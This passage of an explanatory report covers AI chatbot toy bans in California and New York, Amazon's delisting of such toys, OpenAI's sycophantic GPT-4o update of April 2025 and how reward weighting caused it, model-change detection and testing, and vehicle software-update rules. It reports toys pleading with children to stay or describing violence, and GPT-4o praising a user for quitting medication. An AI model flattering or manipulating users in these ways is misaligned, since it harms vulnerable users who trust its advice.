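American politicians had started to pay attention by early 2026, with the states acting first. In January, Senator Marsha Blackburn brought a Miko robot to a hearing and complained that it told children things like "please don't go!" (Education Week, *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, 2026). In March, two other senators asked the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, to investigate whether Mattel and other companies were marketing unsuitable AI toys to parents (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026).

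California's Senate passed SB 867 by 39 votes to none, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. The law temporarily bans the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots for children under 16, according to *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026). The version before legislators in August covered products for anyone under 18, so they appear to have lowered the age late in the process. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that the sales ban will last four years, which takes it to 2031.

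New York followed on November 24 with a five-year ban on making, distributing and selling toys that let children talk to AI chatbots. Companies that break it face penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. The ban will not apply during the 2026 holiday season, but Governor Kathy Hochul said she hoped signing it would alert parents before they finished their shopping.

Amazon's decision had a quicker effect. On November 23 more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. They also asked the companies to warn existing owners and offer refunds. Amazon first replied that sellers had to comply with the law. *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by December 2 Amazon was removing toys from brands it had not approved.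 By then it was also requiring sellers to meet new safety and privacy rules.

Amazon removed products from Miko, Curio, Ebloma, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo and Fitkol, according to a list by the children's advocacy group Fairplay reported in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). NBC News had gotten Contixo's plush cat to describe rape and executions in detail. AI companions for adults stayed on sale, and Fairplay said that a few children's toys had "slipped through the cracks". eBay had not followed Amazon by December 2, according to *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026).

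Amazon has more influence over toy makers than PIRG does, because it can cut off their sales. But it has not explained how it will approve brands, and a single test would be out of date as soon as the toy's AI model changed. Sellers could be required to report every model change and allow Amazon to repeat the tests.

The state bans largely avoid this difficulty because they depend on whether a toy contains a companion chatbot, which an inspector can usually find out by talking to it. The inspector doesn't need to know which model the toy uses or predict how it will behave an hour later. Age limits are harder to apply. The coalition found many toys on Amazon that sellers promoted for children as young as three but officially listed for ages 16 to 18. A ban on sales also leaves children with the toys they already have, and makers are still free to change the models in those toys.

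A toy could also become a chatbot after purchase. Mattel's Hello Barbie, sold from 2015, sent a child's words to a server, which picked a reply from thousands of prewritten lines. The maker of a similar doll today could replace those lines with a language model without changing the doll itself, so an inspection before the sale would not have found a chatbot.

### Scrutiny or a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that toy makers are putting technology designed for adults into products for the people least able to judge it. A three-year-old cannot read a warning, recognise an invented answer or report a fault. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), also worries that the toys will displace time with other people. Nobody yet knows how several years with an artificial best friend affect a child, and harm to relationships might appear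 long after the toy has gone. Cross argues that a temporary ban gives companies and regulators time to decide what place, if any, AI should have in toys. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reports that campaigners who want more states to act say parents cannot leave the decision to manufacturers.

In Common Sense Media's poll of parents, 22% wanted AI toys to act as companions and 56% did not. This is a good reason to stop designing toys that plead with children to stay, but a weaker reason to ban a toy that teaches vocabulary and switches itself off after ten minutes.

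In *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, Sameer Hinduja (2026), who studies how young people use technology, uses Kumma as evidence against a ban on AI toys. He argues that public testing found the fault and public attention forced FoloToy to correct it within weeks, while the toy remained legal. He would prefer enforceable standards, because a ban treats a company that gives parents transcripts, deletes recordings and provides working controls the same as one that does none of this, which removes a reason to invest in safety.

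PIRG's November test supports Hinduja's account of Kumma, since the repair seems to have lasted for a year. Alilo's bunny is a counterexample. Scrutiny also reaches few toys. The coalition found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site alone, so PIRG's 2026 test of seven toys covered at most 14% of them. Kumma's repair also depended on OpenAI choosing to cut off the toy's maker, which puts more pressure on a company than bad publicity alone.

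Hinduja's other main argument is that bans would make it harder to learn how AI toys affect children. A short visit to a laboratory can't show what a year with an AI toy does to a child, and researchers will struggle to study this if families can't buy one. He cites a University of Cambridge study that watched 14 young children play with an AI toy. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard and answered that it was a happy little bot. In response, the researchers called for standards, tests with real children before release, and clear labels. Hinduja's argument has some force, but two state bans would not end all research. Families in other states and countries can still buy the toys, and researchers could study children who already have one. A state could also exempt supervised trials from its ban.

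Bans may also push children towards something worse. Hinduja points out that a child without an AI teddy may still use a chatbot on a phone or tablet, often with fewer safeguards and no transcript for a parent. In a national survey he conducted with a colleague, three in five American teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience. This is a strong argument for regulating chatbots on phones as well, but it applies less to toys for three-year-olds, who are much less likely than teenagers to have their own phone.

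Hinduja thinks a toy is easier to regulate than an app because it has an identifiable manufacturer. FoloToy is identifiable, but its customers still can't tell who provides the model. A useful standard would therefore have to make the manufacturer name the model, record each change and repeat the safety tests after a swap. American toy rules, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission enforces, deal mainly with physical dangers such as lead and small parts, and a toy's lead content doesn't change overnight the way its model can.

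Repeating the tests properly would take a lot of work. Suppose a toy goes wrong in one long conversation out of ten. A tester who holds a single conversation will miss the fault nine times out of ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs 29 conversations:

1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95

At an hour each, that is 29 hours of conversation with one toy running one model. Kumma's owners could choose between several models, and each model would need its own tests. Software could hold most of the conversations, but only if FoloToy gave testers access to the whole system, including its filters, and told them whenever the model changed.

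## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: detecting a change in a hosted model

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. GPT-4o was also the default model in the Kumma toy bear when PIRG tested the toy later that year. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have, which researchers call sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. OpenAI went back to an earlier version within days.

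OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it, and later explained in some detail why the tests missed the problem. Few makers of toys or speakers could test a model as thoroughly.

### From release to reversal

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. In its *Model Release Notes* for April 25, OpenAI promised better problem-solving and "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive in conversation. OpenAI had not noticed that the updated model would also agree with people more, so it did not mention this.

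Users noticed the change over the weekend. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025), citing BBC News, describes a screenshot one user posted in which ChatGPT appeared to be "proud" of them for deciding to come off their medication. OpenAI was also watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

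OpenAI repaired the model in two steps, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm without changing the model's weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

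### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o by training it further, first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model answers many prompts, OpenAI's system scores the answers, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

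The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins:

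honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74
flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

If user approval rises to 40% of the total, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 against 0.68. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though each signal's score for each answer is unchanged.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Anyone who approves changes one at a time could therefore miss problems that appear only when the changes are combined.

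### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

OpenAI checked the update with sets of test questions, safety evaluations, hands-on trials by its own experts, and an A/B test that gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The test questions gave good results, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model can do the most harm to someone who sincerely wants advice.

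The A/B test had a subtler weakness, because one of the things it measured was how often people pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on those ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on that measure. Adding participants would have made the result more precise, but it would not have helped the test detect flattery.

Some of the experts said that the model felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these vague misgivings, which it later said was "the wrong call". The decision is easy to understand, since a company that blocked every update over a few testers' doubts would release very little, but the experts were the only part of the process that gave any warning.

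OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the figures look good, and to announce subtle updates along with their known limitations. Its release notes suggest it has kept at least part of the last promise. In January 2026, for example, it announced a change to only the system prompt behind ChatGPT's default personality.

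### Which products the update could reach

Product makers usually reach OpenAI's models through its API, and each request specifies a model by name. Some names refer to a snapshot, a version OpenAI saved under a particular date. Others are aliases, which OpenAI can point to a newer version at any time. Two products "using GPT-4o" could therefore have had very different exposure to the April update.

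| What the product used | Exposure to the April 2025 update |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT itself | Received the faulty version |
| `chatgpt-4o-latest`, an alias that follows ChatGPT | At risk, but only if OpenAI moved the alias before the reversal |
| `gpt-4o`, the general alias | Probably none, because it pointed to an older snapshot |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` or another dated snapshot | None from this update |
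| Another company's model | None |

The faulty version may never have reached the API through the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest`. OpenAI had released its previous update, on March 27, to ChatGPT and this alias together. In April, however, developers could not yet use the new version through the API on the day of its release, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). OpenAI's accounts also mention only ChatGPT. The faulty version might well have reached the API if users had taken a few weeks to complain.

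OpenAI now offers a similar alias, `chat-latest`. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers, the company introduced it on May 5, 2026 and had updated the model behind it four times by October 7. OpenAI recommends other models for finished products. A toy that used `chat-latest` throughout that period would have run on five different models in about five months.

### Noticing that a model has changed

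Concern about such changes goes back at least to 2023, when researchers at Stanford and Berkeley found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without edits had fallen from 52% to 10% between March and June. Critics replied that the study had measured a change in presentation more than a loss of ability, because the later version often put formatting marks around its code. Either change would have caused failures in a product that ran the code automatically.

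More recent research tries to detect changes without waiting for a product to break. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints, the internet addresses that serve particular models, over more than four months. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In each check, the researchers requested a single token and recorded these probabilities. If the probabilities shifted and stayed shifted, the model or the software running it had probably changed.

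They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 15% of those they watched. When they asked some of the companies to confirm earlier suspected changes, two replied that they could not share details, and one of these, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. All but three of the 37 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be especially stable because anyone can keep a copy of the weights. But the method works only where a company reveals the probabilities, which OpenAI does not do for GPT-6 Astra, for example, so the sample may contain unusually many open-weight models.

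*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a way around this. The method uses prompts on which a model is almost evenly divided between different outputs, because even a tiny change to the model can shift which output it favours. Repeating those prompts and comparing the answers costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives, and the researchers tried it on 131 endpoints. But they have to find suitable prompts for each endpoint, and may have to search again after a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids that search by using one fixed set of prompts for every model and accumulating evidence over time.

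Even a dated snapshot of a model may change. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) asks whether an endpoint labelled `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` has the same configuration today as when someone evaluated it last month. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI kept the names of two GPT-6 models when it fixed a fault in how they received images, and it advised customers who used images to repeat their tests.

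All these methods can detect that something has changed, but they can't show whether the change matters. A harmless change to the servers might set off an alarm. OpenAI announced the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so people already knew the model had changed. They still needed to know how its advice had changed, and that requires deciding what good advice looks like and testing for it.

### Test Before You Deploy: contracts, tests and gates

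Chishti and colleagues propose that the company using a model do this itself, because a provider cannot anticipate every customer's needs. Their proposal has three parts, which they illustrate with an assistant that writes software.

The company first writes production contracts, which are rules with measurable limits for what the model must do in this particular product. For the programming assistant, a contract might require that database code pass a set of tests and that structured data follow a strict format. A toy maker could require that the toy never say where to find medicines and always tell an injured child to fetch an adult.

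The company then builds a regression suite, a collection of prompts grouped by the kind of harm a failure would cause. It runs every prompt several times and records the model's name and the time. It scores each group separately because a large improvement in one group could otherwise hide a dangerous decline in another.

The last part is the compatibility gate, which compares each group's score with the contract. In the example, more than 95% of the database code must pass, all the structured data must have the right format, and none of the code may fail the security tests. If the new version fails to meet any of these requirements, the company does not adopt it until someone has reviewed the failure. The company may rewrite its prompts, change the product or keep using the old model, and then run the tests again.

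The small trial with Claude models described earlier showed why separate scores are useful. Database and login functions mostly kept working from one model to another, but structured data caused more trouble. One model wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and another put its answer inside unrequested information. A person might hardly care, but software that expected a fixed format could fail.

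Chishti and colleagues admit that they chose their limits by intuition. A requirement of no failures is particularly hard to check, because a model that passes 300 out of 300 tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1%. The gate also needs an old version to fall back on. If a company uses an alias, customers may already be talking to the new model by the time the company finds out that it fails the tests.

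In April 2025, a gate would have caught the problem only if the contract had covered sycophancy. A company that helps people manage their medicines might have thought to include the case of a user who wants to stop taking them. The maker of a recipe assistant probably would not have, even though its customers could also ask about stopping their medicines.

### Explain the Change: a fall in urgent-care advice

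Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, compared a small model's behaviour before and after they trained it on bad medical advice. The model had half a billion parameters. They gave both versions 93 prompts describing urgent medical situations and used software to search the answers for phrases recommending immediate help.

The original model recommended urgent care for 29.0% of the prompts (27 of 93) and the altered one for 10.8% (10 of 93). The drop of 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 29.0) is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Retraining from different random starting points gave similar results.

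The researchers trained a comparison model the same way on correct medical advice. It recommended urgent care for 36.6% of the prompts, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The harmful content of the training data therefore caused the fall, rather than retraining itself. When they repeated the experiment with a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the rate fell from 46.2% to 2.2%.

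The researchers then looked for the cause inside the small model. The two versions differed most in the third-to-last of its 24 layers. When they replaced the altered model's internal activity in that layer with the original's, the rate rose to 22.6%, so the layer was at least partly responsible. The altered model also gave more weight to the word "mild" in the prompt they examined in detail. These findings required access to the layers of both versions, which an outsider testing a hosted model would not have.

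Ciaperoni and colleagues put their findings into a "transition report", which records the change, the evidence for its cause and the questions still open. A product maker could ask its provider for such a report before accepting a new model. The report would also be useful evidence on whether the change is legally substantial, but it could not settle the question.

The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates damage medical advice, because the researchers set out to damage it. A search for set phrases can also misjudge answers that express urgency in other words. The original model already failed to recommend urgent care for 71% of the urgent prompts, so a company that tested only for changes could have approved that model as a satisfactory starting point.

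### How many tests it takes

Ninety-three prompts were enough in that experiment because the change was enormous. For smaller changes, a standard formula gives the number of tests that each version needs:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the failure rate before the update and p₂ is the rate after it. The number 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test raises a false alarm about one time in twenty when nothing has changed. The number 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real change from p₁ to p₂ four times out of five.

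For an increase from 1% to 2%, the calculation is:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

The numbers rise quickly as faults become rarer, even though the update doubles the failure rate in every row of this table.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Tests of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
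| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 23.5 million |

Software can send 235,000 questions, but something also has to judge the answers. Suppose an automatic judge wrongly marks one good answer in 1,000 as harmful. If one answer in 10,000 is actually harmful, the judge will raise about ten false alarms for every real fault. The false alarms partly hide the increase, so each version then needs about 1.8 million tests.

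Rare faults therefore tend to appear first in public use. A tester who asks 2,300 questions has about a one-in-five chance of seeing a fault that affects one answer in 10,000. The hypothetical fleet introduced earlier, which handles 200 million exchanges a day, would give 20,000 faulty answers on the first day.

Testers need far fewer questions if they know which topic causes the failures. Suppose the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000 because one conversation in 100 is about cleaning products, and one in 100 of those goes wrong. A test that asks only about cleaning products needs 2,300 questions instead of 235,000. This is the best argument for grouping tests by risk, as Chishti and colleagues do, but testers have to identify the risk first.

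More groups also mean more false alarms. If a company checks 20 groups at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even when the new model is no worse. It can use a stricter level, but then it needs more tests in each group.

The sycophancy in the April 2025 update was common enough that users found it within days, and a few hundred well-chosen questions might have revealed it. OpenAI missed it because it was measuring other things, so more of the same tests would not have helped.

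### Pinning, staged release, rollback and logs

Version pinning would have protected a product from the April update and gives a company time to test a replacement. In January 2026, OpenAI moved the alias for a small voice model, `gpt-realtime-mini`, to a newer snapshot. According to a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, the newer snapshot handled languages other than English worse than the October 2025 one. Companies that had named the October snapshot could keep using it for another six months.

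Pinning a model also preserves its faults. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-5 model to respond better to people in distress. A product pinned to the August version would presumably have missed the improvement. A company that pins a model still has to follow the provider's announcements and decide whether keeping the old version has become more dangerous than updating.

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of customers and compares them with everyone else. This solves much of the sample-size problem. If the invented fleet's maker updated 1% of its devices, those devices would handle 2 million exchanges a day. The maker could detect a doubling in the rate of harmful answers from 1 in 10,000 in about three hours, and a doubling from 1 in a million in about 12 days. These times assume that it checks every answer accurately. If it waited for complaints,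 and customers reported one in every thousand harmful answers, a rate of 2 in a million would produce about one report from the updated devices every 250 days.

The people in the first stage also bear the risk. OpenAI said after April 2025 that it would sometimes add a trial stage for volunteers, which is fairer than choosing customers without asking them. But volunteers may be unusually keen on AI, and few will be young children. A toy company could test an update on adults first and then release it slowly.

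Rollback, the return to an earlier version, limits the damage when other methods fail. For example, in June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model after less than a week because its automatic monitoring had detected more answers that its filters flagged as problematic. OpenAI did not have to depend on user complaints because the filters already looked for that kind of content, but they would not necessarily have flagged flattery.

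Some mistakes last longer than that. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced the time one of its ChatGPT models spent on difficult questions under the "Extended" setting, and restored it 25 days later. A rollback also can't undo what people did on the model's advice. Someone who stopped taking medicine because of ChatGPT's answers would not have known from the next day's better answers that the earlier ones were faulty.

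A company needs logs to find such people or to investigate a complaint. For each exchange, it should record at least the time, the exact model version, and the versions of the system prompt and filters. A model alias is not enough, because the model it refers to can change. Keeping every conversation people have at home would put their privacy at risk, so a sensible compromise would be to record the versions every time but keep the words only when a customer reports a problem or has agreed to help with testing. Even these limited records would have made the conversation in the Toronto Tesla easier to investigate.

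### Old models disappear

A company can pin a model only while the provider still runs it. After the shutdown date, a request for the old snapshot returns an error, as Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters* explains. The next table gives the lifetimes of some models in OpenAI's API. Its sources are *Deprecation notice*, a forum discussion that reproduces an email from OpenAI and adds lists compiled by a user, and endoflife.date, a site that tracks how long software remains in service.

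| Model | Date of release or version | Last day in the API | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | June 13, 2023 | October 23, 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4o, first version | May 13, 2024 | October 23, 2026 | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| gpt-realtime-mini, first version | October 6, 2025 | July 23, 2026 | 9 months |

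A car or a speaker may last ten years. If each model lasted 21 months, like GPT-4.1, and the maker always adopted the next one on the day it came out, the maker would have to swap the product's model five times. With GPT-5's lifetime of 16 months, it would have to do so seven times. In practice, a company spends some months designing and testing its product, so the product would use each model for less time.

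Every model swap requires another round of tests, and the provider sets the deadline. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5. In the forum discussion, users complain about losing models they had spent a long time adapting to their needs. Some also say the newer version of a text-to-speech model follows instructions less well than the version OpenAI was withdrawing, although OpenAI recommends another model for that purpose.

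Consumers have even less control. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which surprised many users (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). After users objected, OpenAI brought it back for some paying customers. It then retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with two weeks' notice of the date (OpenAI, 2026).

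Providers have good reasons to retire models. Each one takes up computing capacity and needs maintenance, and an old model may lack protections that newer ones have. A provider could still offer longer support to makers of durable products, probably at a higher price.

A product maker can also run an open-weight model on its own servers or inside the device. It could then use the same weights for ten years, though it would have to pay for the servers and fix security flaws itself. The 34 suspected changes to open-weight models run by hosting companies suggest that renting one would not give the maker the same control. The maker also has to stay in business. If a toy company closes while its bears still request a retired snapshot, nobody will choose a new model and the bears will stop answering.

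## Vehicle update rules: approval and recall of remotely changed software

Car makers often have less freedom to decide how thoroughly to test new software than a toy company that rents a model. Remote updates could alter a car's brakes or steering long before dashboards had chatbots, and regulators wrote rules for those updates. UN and Chinese rules require the maker to take certain steps before releasing an update. The United States leaves those steps to the maker and relies on recalls if the result is dangerous.

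### How UN Regulation No. 156 works

Many countries use type approval, in which an authority tests a sample vehicle before sale and approves every vehicle built to the same design. Separate UN regulations cover steering, braking and other systems. A software update can change an approved system years after those tests, so UN Regulation No. 156, which took effect in January 2021, sets rules for updates. Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156* reproduces the original English text.

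The maker first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, check, send and record updates. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can check at any time that the maker still qualifies. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, describes this as an audit that includes interviews. The authority also tests one vehicle of each type to confirm that the maker has done what its documents describe.

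Software that matters to a vehicle's approval gets an identification number called the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so steering software, which falls under Regulation No. 79, has an R79SWIN. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions each number covers, with data such as a hash, which is a short code calculated from a file and used to check whether the file has been altered.

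The number has to change only when an update leads to a new or extended approval, so two cars can show the same number while running slightly different software. This is much like an AI model alias, which can stay the same while the model behind it changes. An authority would have to request the register to see the difference.

Before each update, the maker must check whether it will affect approved systems, other systems that depend on the updated one, or functions that were missing or switched off when the authority approved the car. The maker must also consider whether the original test results still cover the car. It records its conclusions even when the update needs no approval. If the update affects the approved design, the maker notifies the authority, which can accept the change or require a new test report.

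Much of this relies on the maker's own judgement. A maker that wrongly concludes that an update does not affect the steering will not ask for approval, and the authority may not find out until it next inspects the records.

Drivers get less protection than the authorities. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), the maker must show that the vehicle's user can learn the following before an update:

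- its purpose;
- any changes to the vehicle's functions;
- how long it should take;
- which functions may be unavailable in the meantime;
- any instructions for installing it safely.

After an update, the user must be able to find out whether it worked and what it changed. The regulation doesn't require the user's consent. Its definition of "vehicle user" also includes the maker's own employees and authorised technicians, so a maker could argue that telling a technician is enough, which would defeat much of the purpose of the notice.

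### Which countries apply it

GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, listed 61 parties applying the regulation in April 2026. They are the EU, its 27 member states and 33 other countries, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Turkey. The United States, Canada and China are not on the list. Parties accept each other's approvals under the regulation, but each decides whether to make it compulsory.

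According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, the EU's software update rules have applied to all new vehicle types since July 2024. Since July 7, 2026, they have also applied to new cars of older types if the maker sends updates that affect approved characteristics. Many cars on European roads were built before these dates.

Regulators are still revising the update rules. The United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026) announced amendments that became binding on June 4. In documents that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, Germany described a case in which one authority certified the maker's update system and another approved the vehicle, which made enforcement difficult. Germany wanted a single authority to do both. Britain objected that this would have huge consequences for makers that work with several authorities.

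A November 2025 action plan addresses the assumption that a product stays as it was when sold. It explains that vehicles must comply at several times, not only when they enter the market. Consumer-product law still concentrates on the first sale and has no equally detailed way to track later changes.

### China's filing system

China's industry ministry, MIIT, and its market regulator, SAMR, issued a joint notice on remote updates in February 2025. It covers cars that can receive such updates and have a driver-assistance system that steers or controls speed while the driver supervises. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*, an analysis by a law firm, explains that the notice divides updates into four groups:

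| Kind of update | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters alone | File the update with the authorities, then release it |
| Changes those parameters | Obtain a permit for the changed product and file the update |
| Concerns autonomous driving | Obtain a permit under the rules for admitting vehicles to the market |
| Repairs a defect | Follow the recall rules, and stop making and selling the defective cars |

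The main technical parameters are the specifications that a maker registers for each model. The notice expanded them to include driver assistance, parking assistance, human-computer interaction and information about remote updates. Makers had until June 1, 2025 to supply the new details for models already on the market.

Unlike the UN regulation, the Chinese rules require a filing even for an update that doesn't affect anything the authorities have approved. The maker files with both MIIT and SAMR. An annex to the notice, *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, requires the maker to identify each update uniquely, keep the original and updated software versions, and record what the update changed. The maker must also file the internet addresses of the servers that send its updates.

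In China, the annex requires the maker to tell users much the same things as the UN regulation does, and also to obtain their confirmation before installing the update. But users may not feel they have much of a choice if the only alternative is to keep software with a known fault.

SAMR reviews the filings and inspects updates partly to stop makers from using them to conceal defects. Otherwise, a company could fix dangerous brakes with an update, and neither the regulator nor the owner would learn that they had been dangerous. A draft from August 2025 would explicitly ban using updates to conceal defects. According to Yicai Global's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*, it would also ban makers from releasing updates without filing them or testing them thoroughly. Consultation closed on September 15, 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Notice on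 strengthening recall, production consistency supervision, and standardised publicity* still lists the draft as under consideration.

The notice sets no penalties of its own, so older laws apply. According to CMS, a maker that fails to file required information or a recall plan can be fined 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, but only if it ignores an order to correct the failure. For a company that updates a million cars, the maximum would be 0.2 yuan a car. Refusing to cooperate with a defect investigation carries a larger penalty of up to a million yuan and, in severe cases, loss of the company's licence.

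China has since added a mandatory technical standard for vehicle software updates, which took effect on January 1, 2026, and a separate standard for remote recalls. GII Korea's *Smart Car OTA Industry Report* calls this the start of an "era of mandatory standards".

### The American recall that needs no garage

American car makers certify their own vehicles, so they can release an update without asking NHTSA, the road-safety regulator. If a maker decides that its cars have a safety defect, it must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days, notify owners, and repair the cars for free. This legal process is called a recall, whether the repair happens in a garage or over the air.

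In October 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall for a remote update to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Tesla had sent the update after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles, to help Autopilot detect their flashing lights. NHTSA reminded the company that US law already required a maker to file a recall when it uses a remote update to reduce an unreasonable safety risk. China's draft would make the same requirement explicit.

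One of the largest recalls of this kind came in December 2023 and covered 2,031,220 Teslas, nearly every one the company had sold in the United States. NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. It was concerned that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, did too little to stop drivers from misusing it. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but sent an update with more prominent warnings and additional checks on drivers' attention.

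The alleged defect in this case was how the software interacted with people, not a broken part. The case could therefore be relevant to chatbots, which can also affect a driver's attention when nothing in the car has malfunctioned.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because crashes had continued. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. A high completion rate therefore shows only that the cars received the software.

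The legal recall process gives the public a dated record of the fault, the number of cars affected and the remedy, which release notes promising "improvements" would not. Elon Musk has called the word "recall" outdated and wrong for a remote update. The word can mislead, since owners may picture a trip to the dealer when they may not have to do anything.

### When the update is the fault

In October 2021 Tesla sent a new test version of Full Self-Driving to customers who had volunteered to try it. Within hours, drivers reported false collision warnings, and some cars braked when nothing was in the way. In its defect report to NHTSA, Tesla traced these problems to a communication fault between two chips. The company stopped the release, returned cars to the earlier version and soon released a corrected one. The recall covered 11,704 vehicles, and Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries.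 Almost all the cars had the repair by the time Tesla filed the report.

After a remote update in October 2025, some owners of Jeep's Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, reported that their cars lost power while they were driving, in a few cases at motorway speed. Stellantis, which owns Jeep, withdrew the update and sent out a repair. The cars had seemed normal after the installation, so a check before setting off might not have revealed the fault.

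UN Regulation No. 156 requires that a car be able to return to its previous software, or enter a safe state, after a "failed or interrupted update". This safeguard might not have helped here, because an update that installs correctly but cuts the power an hour later has arguably not failed in that sense. The rule requiring the maker to test software before sending it is more relevant. However, the authority assesses the maker's testing method and does not normally repeat the tests for each update, so a bad update can still get through a good procedure.

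The Chinese rules have a similar limit. Officials could have used a filing afterwards to identify which cars had received the update, but the filing would not have revealed the fault.

Tesla's faulty version of Full Self-Driving reached fewer than 12,000 cars because the company had limited it to testers. But the testers were driving on public roads among people who had not volunteered for the test.

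### Four changes to a talking car

All these rules assume an update is something a maker sends to a car. The following table applies them to four changes a company might make to an assistant like Grok, whose model runs on a server. The entries are interpretations, because no authority appears to have ruled on such a case.

| Change | UN Regulation No. 156 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
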